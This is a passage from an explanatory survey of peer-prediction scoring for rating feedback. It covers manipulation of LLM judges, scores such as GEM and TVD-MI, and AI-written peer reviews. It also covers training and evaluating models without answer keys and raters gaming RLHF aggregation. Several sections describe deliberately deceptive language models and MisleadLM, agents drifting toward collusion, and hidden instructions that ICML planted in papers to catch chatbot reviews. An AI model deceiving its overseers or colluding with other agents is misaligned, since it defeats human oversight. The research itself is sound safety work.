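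### Newer judges and their biases

Other researchers have found many biases in LLM judges. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists several, including favoring an answer for its position, length or sentiment, or because the judge wrote it. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that judges that handle images as well as text have the same problems, and that length sways them more than position does.

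The biases differ between models. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. A rater who pads her reviews would therefore gain under some judges and lose under others.

The 2026 comparison by Xu and colleagues points the same way. Across four judges and seven datasets, meaningless padding significantly raised the grades in 7 of 28 cases, while rephrasing did so in 22. The researchers also shifted the opinions in a text, for example by making every claim stronger or more hedged. Counting all the manipulations, they ran 30 tests on each evaluator:

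| Evaluator | Manipulation tests in which the score rose |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 20 |
| GPT-5 mini as judge | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 18 |
| GEM | 7 |
| The new statement-by-statement score | 0 |

The new score, described in the previous section, uses Claude Haiku 4.5, which was easy to manipulate as a judge. It also leaves the rater's text unchanged, so rewriting can't explain its resistance to manipulation. Its resistance is therefore better evidence for the formula than the original GEM tests.

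On some texts, the judges still rewarded superficial work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded medical answers written from weak context 1.18 standard deviations higher than the originals, and GPT-5 mini graded them 1.01 higher. The judges in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may do better.

An LLM judge is probably the better choice for estimating the quality of a dataset whose raters have already been paid, because they no longer have a reason to chase the score. But if the collector intends to pay bonuses based on the scores, raters will soon learn what raises them, and he should give up some accuracy for a score that is harder to inflate.

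However, all of these tests used changes the researchers had chosen in advance, so zero failures out of 30 shows only that the new score resists familiar tricks. Nobody searched for the changes that would raise GEM or the new score the most, as a determined rater or a training algorithm would. Xu and colleagues recommend such a search for future work.

### Ranking language models as reviewers

Xu and colleagues also used GEM to rank language models by how well they review papers. Their GRE-bench (Generating Review Evaluation Benchmark) gives each model the text of the 300 ICLR papers and scores its reviews against human ones. Because new papers and reviews appear every year, the researchers can keep replacing the papers with ones the models haven't seen in training.

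They used three versions of the score. The first is GEM, the second is GEM-S with the abstract as its synopsis, and the third is GEM-S with a synopsis that also lists the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors mention themselves. Some of the results were:

| Model | GEM | GEM-S (abstract) | GEM-S (abstract and authors' own claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 25.8 | 11.5 | 5.9 |
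| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22.8 | 9.6 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 7.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.3 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3 | 7.2 | 1.9 |

Several large models outscored the human reviewers on the first two versions, but the humans beat every model on the third. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong models are good at finding what authors say about their own work, which human reviewers don't bother to repeat. Claude 3 Opus's score fell by more than three quarters when the synopsis included the abstract and the authors' claims. So whether models or people write more informative reviews depends on what the collector counts as already known.

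The researchers see the rankings as further support for GEM, because larger models generally ranked above smaller ones from the same family. But GEM put GPT-3.5 Turbo above DeepSeek-R1, a much more capable model, and only the two versions of GEM-S ranked DeepSeek-R1 higher.

The absolute size of the scores means little. Xu and colleagues recalculated them with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 instead of the 70-billion-parameter version used in the table. The models' ranking hardly changed (the correlation for GEM was 0.93), but Claude 3 Opus's GEM score rose from 25.8 to 60.9. Both figures are supposed to estimate the same mutual information, so at least one must be wrong by more than 17 points. Much of the error may come from the baseline, which is the same for every model and so doesn't affect their order.

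### Asking whether two texts share a source

TVD-MI, the evaluator in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025), uses a language model to judge whether two responses come from the same source, such as the same paper, instead of using probabilities of whole texts. Some pairs do share a source, and the evaluator creates others by pairing responses to different sources. The score is the share of same-source pairs that the model identifies correctly, minus the share of mixed pairs that it mistakes for same-source pairs. If those shares are 90% and 15%, the score is 0.75.

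This method applies Dasgupta and Ghosh's idea for labels to whole texts. It estimates the same kind of mutual information, which is based on absolute differences instead of logarithms. It works with any chatbot, while GEM needs the probability of every token.

Robertson and Koyejo also have a theoretical reason to avoid logarithms. They prove a limit on how much information anyone can reliably establish by counting how often each pair of reports occurs in a sample, without assuming anything about how the reports are distributed. For ordinary mutual information, this limit grows only with the logarithm of the sample size, and it is about 15 points for 300 pairs and a small chance of error. Most of the GEM scores on GRE-bench are higher, so accepting them requires trusting the language model's probabilities. The score based on absolute differences can't exceed 1, and a moderate sample is enough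 to establish a value close to that maximum.

One test of TVD-MI used translations, summaries and peer reviews. GPT-4o mini wrote about 30 versions of each text, some faithful and others lazy or deliberately misleading. The same model then acted as both the TVD-MI evaluator and an LLM judge. When the judge couldn't see the source, it rated the bad peer reviews well above the good ones. On average, TVD-MI scored the faithful versions above the others in all ten datasets.

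The researchers then made four mechanical changes to the surface of summaries of Reddit posts. They measured how often each evaluator scored a pair of faithful summaries above a pair in which one was bad, so that 0.5 is chance:

| Evaluator | Success rate across the four changes |
|---|---|
| TVD-MI | 0.71 to 0.76 |
| GPPM | 0.56 to 0.61 |
| A score similar to GEM | 0.55 to 0.62 |
| LLM judge with the source | 0.54 to 0.67 |
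| LLM judge without the source | 0.46 to 0.51 |

TVD-MI kept most of its ability to distinguish good summaries from bad ones, but its scores rose under all four changes. A rater paid in proportion to her score would still have gained, so TVD-MI isn't fully manipulation-resistant.

The method barely beat chance on peer reviews, where the same success rate was 0.544 even before any changes. It gave faithful reviews an average score of 0.901, lazy ones 0.894 and real human reviews 0.818. The lazy reviews may have scored higher than the human ones because GPT-4o mini had written nearly everything they were compared with, and texts by the same model tend to mention the same things.

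A yes-or-no question about a whole text is also a coarse measure. In their 2026 comparison, Xu and colleagues found that TVD-MI never rose in the 30 manipulation tests, but it failed to fall in 15 of the 37 tests in which they made a text worse. A score that hardly changes is difficult to inflate, so resistance to manipulation is of little use unless the score also falls when information is missing. The statement-by-statement score, a finer version of TVD-MI, did well on both kinds of test.

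Another drawback of the original method is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of models compared, as *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out. With 30 versions of each text, Robertson and Koyejo needed 870 comparisons per item.

They also warn that TVD-MI measures what a response shares with others, not whether it is correct. They didn't test anyone who deliberately tried to maximise that overlap, for instance by including as much detail from the source as possible, useful or not. The data processing inequality doesn't protect against this, because the extra detail is real information, even if nobody needs it.

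### When AI writes the reviews used for comparison

GEM needs human reviews to compare against, though they don't have to come from experts. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that if every reviewer submitted a review written by GPT-4o, GPT-4o would probably get the highest score.

The trouble can start long before that point. Return to the example in which careful raters are right 80% of the time, and suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to theirs. Some of the peers copy its verdicts. If the language model forecasts perfectly, the expected GEM-S scores are:

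| Share of peers who copy the chatbot | Honest rater | Rater who copies the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.066 | 0.029 |
| 14% | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 21% | 0.057 | 0.082 |

Copying scores higher than honest work when more than about 14% of the peers copy. Real reviewers use different chatbots and prompts, so the true threshold is probably higher.

But AI use in peer review is already well above 14%. The detection company Pangram Labs analysed 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 and judged 21% of them to be entirely AI-generated, according to *Скандал в света на ИИ*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Some reviewers use language models even where they are banned. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that at ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, 22.5% of the reviewers who had to work without them admitted in an anonymous survey to using one anyway.

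ICML's organisers also hid instructions in the papers that would make a chatbot put telltale phrases in its review. Authors had to review other submissions, and this trap caught about 2% of them, according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*. The two percentages cover different groups, but the gap suggests that such traps miss many people, including those who ask a chatbot for help and then write the review themselves.

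AI-written reviews might also help to explain GEM's results in the 2026 comparison. Five of its seven failures were on reviews from ICLR 2026, including a rise in score of 0.07 standard deviations after rephrasing. Xu and colleagues suggest that their rephrasing was more thorough than the original study's because it could also reorganise the review. But rephrasing didn't significantly raise GEM's scores on any of the other six datasets. If a fifth of the ICLR reviews came from chatbots, a review that a chatbot had reorganised may have resembled those reviews more closely, though the researchers didn't test this.

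A collector could try to protect GEM-S by adding a chatbot's review to the synopsis, so that raters earn nothing for what the chatbot would have written. Zhang, Pang and colleagues do the same for labels. Their results suggest that this would protect GEM-S only if the collector's chatbot wrote much the same things as the chatbots the raters use.

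## Using peer prediction as a training reward

In the methods described so far, a score decides what a rater earns or how far a collector trusts her work. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use almost the same score as GEM to train a language model directly. The reports are language models' answers to exam questions, and another language model scores them. No human rater takes part. The researchers have in mind future models that know more than the people who check their answers and could therefore mislead them.

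### Source, target and expert

Each round of scoring has three roles. The source is the model being scored, and the target is another model that answered the same question. The expert is a language model that tries to predict the target's answer, first without the source's answer and then with it. Despite its name, the expert may know very little about the subject.

The models being scored take turns as source and target. For each source s, target t and expert j, the algorithm updates the source's score:

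score of s ← score of s + ln Prⱼ(t's answer, given s's answer) − ln Prⱼ(t's answer)

This is GEM's formula, except that the expert also sees three earlier questions with both models' answers, so it can learn how each model tends to answer.

Slides from a talk by Qiu and colleagues explain why a separate expert is needed. Suppose the models predicted each other's answers, and each earned a reward for predicting well and for being hard to predict. A model could then predict honestly but answer the question at random. With a separate expert, a model submits only its answer and gains by making that answer informative.

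Qiu and colleagues illustrate the score with a question about when the best evidence rule, a legal rule about original documents, does not apply. "Eve" chooses option B and tells a story about a mind-reading specialist. "Ruth" chooses A, and "Grace" chooses D, "All of the above", which appears to be the intended answer. Seeing Eve's answer lowers the log probability that the expert gives to another model's answer from −309.0 to −325.4, so Eve loses 16.4 points. She loses another 5.0 on the remaining model's answer. The scores add up as follows:

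| Source | Gain in predicting the other two | Gain in predicting its own answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | −21.4 | 4.7 | −16.7 |
| Ruth | 19.0 | 15.9 | 34.9 |
| Grace | 9.5 | 24.3 | 33.8 |

Eve's invented story scores lowest, but Ruth's incomplete answer scores slightly higher than Grace's complete one. The totals include how well each answer predicts itself, which doesn't measure agreement with others. The proofs exclude that part, and without it Ruth's lead is much larger.

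### From scores to training pairs

For each question, the researchers keep the answers with the highest and lowest scores. In the example, they would pair Ruth's answer with Eve's and drop Grace's. They then train the model on many such pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

DPO does the work of a reward model and reinforcement learning in one step. It makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one, compared with the model's probabilities before training. For each pair, it minimises

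−ln [ 1 / (1 + exp(−β(g₁ − g₂))) ]

where g₁ and g₂ are the changes in the log probability of the better and worse answers, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. This is the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula from the first section, with β times the change in log probability in place of the reward.

DPO uses only which of the two answers scored higher, so a gap of 1 point counts as much as a gap of 50. The theorems below concern a model that maximises its average score. As with bonuses above a cutoff, the behaviour with the best average isn't always the one most likely to score higher in a comparison, so the theorems don't automatically apply to DPO.

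### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem assumes that all the models and experts share a prior, meaning they hold the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Honest answers and forecasts are then an equilibrium, because an honest answer gives the expert the best basis for its forecast, so no model gains by being the only one to change. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score because, by the data processing inequality, altered answers can't share more information than the honest ones.

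Other equilibria remain, as they do for raters. The models could all give empty answers, or all swap "true" and "false" with an expert that expects the swap. The theorem doesn't establish which equilibrium training will reach. *PROVE* (2026) describes a similar incentive in a different game, where language model agents decide whether to accept each other's work. In that game, accepting work without evidence earned the most whenever the other agent was right more than half the time, so agents that learned from feedback drifted towards collusion.

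Honesty here also means reporting what one believes, even if the belief is false. Suppose half of a set of statements are true, and all the models judge the same 80% correctly and the other 20% incorrectly, calling as many true statements false as false statements true. Their answers always match, so each model has an expected score of 0.693 points. If one model learned the truth about every statement and reported it, its answers would match the others' only 80% of the time, and its expected score would fall to 0.193.

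Qiu and colleagues illustrate a partial answer to this with a puzzle from the 1982 SAT. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn? Most people say three, as did the people who set the test, but the correct answer is four. Someone who knows this can guess that others will say three, while someone who says three is unlikely to predict four. A better-informed model could therefore be the better source even when everyone else is wrong.

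But the model submits only its own answer, so the expert has to work out what that answer implies about the others. An expert that knows the puzzle might take "four" as a sign that the source has avoided a common trap. One that doesn't might expect the target to say "four" too, and the correct source would lose points. Assuming a shared prior rules this out, because it means the expert already understands how the answers are related, but that is a strong assumption for a weak expert. The algorithm also scores the expert's own forecasts, and that score could be used to train the expert, but the experiments didn't use it.

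The second theorem doesn't require a shared prior. It assumes that the models' and experts' priors are drawn independently from the same population and that the differences between them are bounded. With enough models and experts, honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, meaning that with high probability no model can gain more than a small amount, ε, by lying.

"Enough" can be a very large number. One term in the theorem's condition on the size of the group is

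(16L/ε²) × ln(L/ε² + 1/δ)

where δ is the accepted chance of failure and L is the logarithm of the largest ratio between two priors' probabilities for the same answer. If that ratio is 1,000 and δ is 5%, the term is about 360 for an ε of 1 point and about 73,000 for 0.1 points. These are worst-case figures, but the main training experiment used a single expert.

Diversity also helps only where models' errors differ, so adding more models from the same population won't correct a misconception they all share. A model has no reason to reveal information that it knows no one else has. The researchers suggest that in a large, diverse group, no model could be sure it was the only one to know something, and collusion would be harder, but they call these remedies "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

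### Reversing training in deception

To test the score as a reward, Qiu and colleagues first damaged a model and then tried to repair it. They used 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law, and consulted the answer keys only to measure accuracy. The experiment had three steps:

1. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 answers that a model had written to be false but convincing.
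2. They scored answers to the questions with SmolLM-135M as the only expert. It has 0.135 billion parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model they were repairing, and they did not train it for the task.
3. They trained the damaged model with DPO on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers.

The original model answered 50.80% of the questions correctly. The figures printed on the researchers' chart, which appear to be those for peer prediction, are:

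| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | After 400 steps of repair | After 1,600 steps | After 6,400 steps | Share of the drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.10% | 43.75% | 47.75% | 47.70% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.45% | 38.41% | 43.49% | 44.08% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.24% | 34.35% | 41.15% | 43.23% | 54% |

With this many questions, gains of 5 to 9 points can't be due to luck in which ones were chosen. The training recovered between half and three fifths of the drop, which the paper's abstract describes as "most of the drop". Longer training would probably not have recovered much more, because accuracy hardly changed after 3,200 steps.

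The researchers repeated the repair using an LLM judge's grades instead of peer prediction scores. Peer prediction with the small expert produced better results than using either SmolLM-135M or Mistral 7B as the judge, although Mistral is about 50 times the expert's size. The chart gives no exact figures for the judges, so it is unclear how large the difference was.

This is good evidence that a tiny model's scores can provide a useful training signal. The signal also appears with a small model other than SmolLM. When Qwen2.5 0.5B served as the expert, the deceptively trained model scored lower than the original model, and the models trained by peer prediction scored higher than the original.

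The experiment provides less evidence about whether such training makes an ordinary model more truthful. Llama could answer these questions before the researchers damaged it, so the repair may mostly have restored its tendency to give answers it had already learned. Peer prediction training didn't seem to change undamaged models much.

Qiu and colleagues also conclude that peer prediction is robust to optimisation pressure, meaning a model's attempts to raise its score by any means that work. But they fixed the training pairs in advance, so the model never got to try new answers during training and learn from the expert's scores. A reinforcement learning run that scored new answers at every step would be a much harder test. It would also show whether several models trained together settle on honest answers, which is the subject of the theorems.

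### Telling honest models from deceptive ones

The researchers also tested the score as a way to evaluate models. They used Mistral 7B as the expert and compared versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters in the same 85 domains. Larger models tended to score higher.

Scores also tended to be higher in domains where the models were more accurate. The correlation was 0.50 overall, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Each data point is one model's average in one domain, so these figures partly reflect which domains are easy. They don't measure how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones to the same question.

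To test resistance to deception, the researchers instructed some copies of each of three models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B) to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers. The experts had between 0.135 and 7 billion parameters, and models of the same sizes also acted as LLM judges, grading each answer from 1 to 10. They then measured how well each set of scores predicted which answers were honest.

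The judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction tended to do better as the difference in size grew, and it still worked when the models were more than 100 times as large as the expert. Only one pairing in this test had such a large gap, Gemma 2 27B with the 0.135-billion-parameter expert, a ratio of 200. The 405-billion-parameter Llama was in the other test, where it was about 58 times the size of the expert and was not told to deceive.

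These judges are all very small, and some may have had trouble following the grading instructions. The results show that a weak judge can fail where a weak peer prediction expert succeeds, but not how well a leading model would judge another leading model.

The deception was also artificial, so the researchers repeated the test with MisleadLM, a model that had become misleading through ordinary RLHF training, and found the same trend. The trend also held when the models came from three families and half the models were deceptive, so the score was not just measuring resemblance to an honest majority.

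### Does a weaker expert really do better?

Qiu and colleagues explain the trend by comparing the expert to a juror, the target to a defendant and the source to an informant. The informant makes little difference to a capable juror, who can work out most of the case alone, but a weak juror has to rely on the informant, so the informant's honesty helps a lot and deception does a lot of harm.

Two of their other results make it possible to test this explanation. In one, they measured how closely scores tracked whether individual answers were correct, using models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The correlations were:

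| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The correlation becomes negative as experts get stronger. Relying less on the source should only shrink it towards zero, so something else must be happening too. One possibility is that a strong expert already predicts the right answer to an easy question, so a correct answer from the source barely improves its prediction, whereas on a hard question a wrong answer is evidence that the target may also be wrong. Wrong answers would then receive higher rewards on average. Comparing only answers to the same question, as the training pairs do, would remove part of this effect.

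The 7-billion-parameter judge also tracked correctness better than any of the peer prediction experts. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome, but that can't explain most of the shortfall. If half the answers were right and normally distributed scores separated them perfectly from the wrong ones, the correlation would still be about 0.8.

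In the other test, the researchers paired an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model and counted how often the honest one scored higher. Averaging their results over three larger models (with 3 to 7 billion parameters) and three smaller ones (with 0.36 to 1.5 billion) gives:

| Expert | Honest copy wins, larger models | Honest copy wins, smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 0.36B | 77% | 64% |
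| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 77% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 77% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 56% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 61% |

Only the three smallest experts were noticeably better at judging larger models than smaller ones, which fits the juror explanation. However, they were barely better than Qwen2.5 7B on the larger models and worse on the smaller ones. The explanation also can't account for Qwen2.5 3B's poor results or the difference between the two 7-billion-parameter experts. On this evidence, a small expert can match a large one when judging larger models, but being small isn't an advantage in itself. A collector should test several candidates on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

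The choice of expert also mattered when deceptive models were common. In groups of four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, with Mistral 7B as the expert, the deceptive copies scored higher than the honest ones once they made up half the group or more. With SmolLM 0.36B as the expert, the honest copies still scored higher when the group was evenly split, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The deceptive copies were all following the same instruction to deceive, but had not agreed on which false answer to give. The researchers leave such collusion to future work.

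### From models to human raters

These experiments suggest that a model can often distinguish other models' honest answers from those of models told to deceive, without an answer key, and that its scores can help undo training in deception. The experiments don't show how people would respond to being paid according to such scores. The deceptive models gave false answers because of their instructions or earlier training, not to earn more. Honest answers also took them no extra effort, whereas human raters are usually tempted to save time.

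The questions also had right answers, unlike many RLHF comparisons. The near-zero correlation in the humanities is a reason for caution, although even those questions had answer keys.

Qiu and colleagues suggest hiring a diverse group of people to answer alongside the models. This would bring human preferences into the training signal and might make collusion harder, but they haven't tested the idea. People who all consulted the same chatbots would add little diversity.

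Published work also seems to lack the test that matters most to a feedback collector, which is to pay human raters by a peer prediction score, or use one to filter or weight their feedback, and then train a model on the result. Zhang, Pang and colleagues, for example, scored real human labels but used the scores only to detect cheaters.

Other researchers have built the idea into the training formula instead. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) adapts correlated agreement to train a classifier on unreliable labels:

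peer loss = loss(prediction for item 1, label of item 1) − loss(prediction for item 2, label of item 3)

As in Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, a model gains nothing by always giving the most common label. *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* (2020) applies the same subtraction to reinforcement learning and to learning from imperfect demonstrations, so a model that memorises its instructions does badly. Both methods change how a model learns from bad labels, but neither gives people a reason to supply better ones.

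The closest evidence with human labels comes from image classification. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, had three Mechanical Turk workers label each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. They compared methods of training on these labels, including peer loss. The methods consistently performed differently on human mistakes than on the artificial errors researchers usually test them with.

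People tend to make mistakes on the same items, and peer prediction can reward these shared errors as if they were shared knowledge. In one study, three workers labeled each image, and about 18% of the labels were wrong. All three workers agreed on 60% of the images, compared with the roughly 56% expected if their mistakes had been unrelated. Mistakes also tended to involve similar categories, such as cars and trucks. The study doesn't show what effect score-based pay would have, because workers earned 3 cents for every ten images, plus a bonus for doing more than the average amount of work, regardless of accuracy.

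Researchers have also proposed weighting preference data by other measures of quality. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest leaving out raters who contradict themselves, or giving their labels less weight in the reward model's loss. *Users as Annotators* filters and weights feedback from ordinary chatbot users, using performance gaps between models to judge its quality. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies data weighting to reward models trained on real human preferences. A collector could use a peer prediction score in any of these systems, but the score's effect on the trained model would depend on whose labels it removed.

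Return to the example in which a quarter of the labels are coin flips and 80% of careful raters prefer answer A. The reward model should learn a gap of 1.39 but learns 0.97. Suppose the collector now drops the raters with the lowest peer scores, and this removes 80% of the guessers and 20% of the careful raters:

| Careful raters removed | A's share of the remaining labels | Gap the reward model learns |
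|---|---|---|
| None, and no guessers either | 72.5% | 0.97 |
| A random 20% | 77.7% | 1.25 |
| The 20% who prefer B | 96.2% | 3.22 |

If the filter removes careful raters at random, it repairs most of the damage. But if it removes those with minority tastes, as a rule based on agreement might, the reward model ends up much further from the truth than without any filter. To find out which happens, researchers would need to train one model on the filtered labels and another on the unfiltered labels, then compare both models with careful judgments from people chosen without using the filter.

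## Raters who want to change what the model learns

Some raters care more about how the trained model will behave than about their pay. Suppose three groups of users are asked how cautious a model's medical answers should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. The first group wants 2, the second 5 and the third 6. If the collector trains the model to match the average of their reports, honest reports produce 4.33. But if the first group reports 0, the average falls to 3.67, which is closer to what it wants. If the third group then reports 10, the average rises to 5. At that point no group can do better by changing its report, and the first group is worse off than if everyone had been honest.

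If the collector uses the median (the middle report), honest reports produce 5. The first group gains nothing by reporting 0, because the median is still 5. It can move the median only by reporting more than 5, which makes the result worse for it. The third group can only move the median down, which it doesn't want. Theorists call such a rule strategyproof, meaning that each participant does best by being honest, whatever the others report. This is stronger than incentive compatibility, which assumes that the others are honest.

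### Why accuracy pay may not be enough

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) works out when lying is worth its cost, for language model agents that compete to be selected. Each agent earns a quadratic score that falls by d², on average, if it misstates a probability by d. If a point of score is worth η dollars and the lie brings a benefit of b dollars, lying pays whenever

b > η × d²

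A rater who believes 70% but states 80% loses only 0.01 points, or 10 cents at $10 a point. Higher pay rules out larger lies, but small ones always cost little, and a small lie can change the outcome of a close decision.

Lying about comparisons costs more, but it can still be affordable. In the main example of the bonus-penalty payment, a rater who reports the opposite of what she thinks gives up 0.74 points, or about 20 cents at the rate that covers her effort. Reversing fifty choices would cost her $10, which a rater like the contractor who picked the worst answers on purpose might be willing to pay.

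### How raters can game ordinary training

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews research showing that a reward model trained on many people's comparisons works much like the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their average position, or equivalently by how many pairwise comparisons each one wins. Raters who understand the rule can have a reason to misreport their preferences.

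Suppose five raters each compare all the pairs among answers A, B and C. Three of them rank the answers B, A, C from best to worst, and two rank them A, B, C. The two who prefer A can get their way by claiming that C is better than B:

| Answer | Comparisons won if all are honest | Comparisons won if the two lie |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 2 |

The reward model now scores A highest, although most raters prefer B.

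*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies how much harm a single rater can do. In the paper's setup, each rater's reward from an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's measurable features, and each rater has her own weights. She labels a fixed set of comparisons according to the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula, using either her real weights or false ones. She wants the trained model to do well by her real weights, while the collector wants the highest average reward across all raters.

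In a version of one of their examples, one rater cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. Style A scores 0.5 on both features, and style B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. With honest labels, the collector trains the model on style A, and each rater gets a reward of 0.5. If the first rater labels as if she disliked warmth, the collector chooses style B, which raises her reward to 0.75 and lowers the other rater's to 0. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that tries to protect the worst-off rater.

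One rater who misrepresents her preferences can eliminate almost all of the average reward. Suppose ten raters each get a reward of 1 from style A and 0 from style B, while an eleventh gets 0 from A and 0.01 from B. Style B also rhymes, which none of them cares about. If the eleventh rater labels as if she valued rhyme slightly more than ten times as much as each of the others values style A, the collector chooses style B, and the average reward falls from 0.91 to 0.001.

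A rater can fake a strong preference by choosing consistently. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula, a rater whose reward differs by 10 between two answers almost always picks the one with the higher reward. Checks that repeat questions would therefore make a lying rater look unusually careful.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule resembling a separate vote on each issue if raters can change which answer they pick but not how consistently they pick it. That result can't cover every kind of comparison, because the two raters who preferred answer A gained by changing only which answers they picked.

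### The price of ruling out lies

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof training method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best achievable total reward, where k is the number of raters. More data doesn't raise this limit. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under that theorem, if a voting rule can choose among three or more options and no voter can ever gain by lying, one voter must be deciding the outcome alone.

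Suppose ten raters have ten different favourite answers but share the same second choice. Each gets a reward of 1 from her favourite, almost 1 from the second choice and almost nothing from the rest. Training on one rater's favourite produces a total reward of about 1, while the shared second choice would produce almost 10. Picking the deciding rater at random doesn't help, because every favourite is equally bad for the other nine. This is a worst case, and raters with similar tastes would lose much less.

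### Taking the median of raters' preferences

To avoid this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model can adjust each feature independently. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), then works as follows:

1. The collector estimates each rater's weights from her own labels, along with a range of plausible values.
2. For each feature, he finds the medians that these ranges allow.
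3. He judges each possible model by its reward under the least favourable of those medians.
4. He chooses the model that does best on this test.

With plenty of data, using the raters' median weight on each feature amounts to a majority vote on that feature. If the median weight on warmth is positive, the collector makes the model as warm as possible, and if it is negative, as cold as possible. Suppose the raters' weights on warmth are −0.5, 1 and 1. If the collector averages the weights, the first rater can reverse the result by labelling as if her weight were −3, but she can't change the result if the collector uses the median.

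With limited data, a rater may still gain a little by lying. The collector might misread a weak preference, so exaggerating it can protect her from his mistake. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that her gain is at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons she labels. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this limit. They also prove that exaggerating in the right direction doesn't weaken their guarantee for the trained model.

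That guarantee limits the loss in average reward to roughly

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

leaving out constants and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best model's behaviour. The first term shrinks as the number of raters grows, but the second term grows. To keep the second term constant when going from 10 raters to 100, the collector needs 100 times as many comparisons from each. This would be impractical for a project with thousands of contractors, though the formula is an upper limit and actual losses may be smaller.

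The first term also depends on the median approaching the average as more raters are added, which doesn't happen if tastes are lopsided. If two thirds of raters like warmth slightly (a weight of 0.1) and one third strongly dislike it (−1), the median is 0.1 and the average is −0.27. The algorithm would make the model warm no matter how many raters there were, even though a cold model would give a higher average reward.

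Nor can a model adjust every feature independently, because an answer can't be both very short and very detailed. If the collector has to choose between styles A and B from the earlier example, the median can be gamed too:

| Rater | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.45 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0 |
| Third | 0.5 | 1 |
| Median | 0.6 | 0.45 |

Under the median weights, style A scores 0.525 and style B scores 0.45, but the first rater slightly prefers B. If she pretends not to care about warmth, its median weight falls to 0 and B wins. The March 2025 version of the paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how often raters could do this in practice.

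### Giving accurate raters more weight

When the collector doesn't know which raters are reliable, he can let their records decide how much they count. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, have raters state the probability that one answer is better than another. The collector trains on the weighted average of their statements. Once customers have used the model, he learns which answers they preferred, and updates each rater's weight:

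new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The error is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The step size, α, controls how quickly weights change. Because the squared error is a proper scoring rule, a rater who wants as much weight as possible does best by stating her real belief.

For five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12. Suppose a careful rater is right 80% of the time and knows it. If each round has enough comparisons for luck to even out, the weights after 100 rounds are:

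| What the rater states | Average squared error | Weight, compared with the honest rater |
|---|---|---|
| 80% for the answer she believes is better | 0.16 | 100% |
| 100% for that answer | 0.20 | 61% |
| 50% every time, without reading | 0.25 | 33% |
| 20% for the answer she believes is better | 0.52 | 1% |

A persistent saboteur thus loses nearly all her influence. However, the exact form of the update matters, because raters can gain by misreporting their beliefs under some similar methods. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) shows this for Hedge, whose weights shrink exponentially with the squared error. With one comparison and a decay rate of 1, a rater whose true belief is 80% would maximise her expected weight by stating about 90%.

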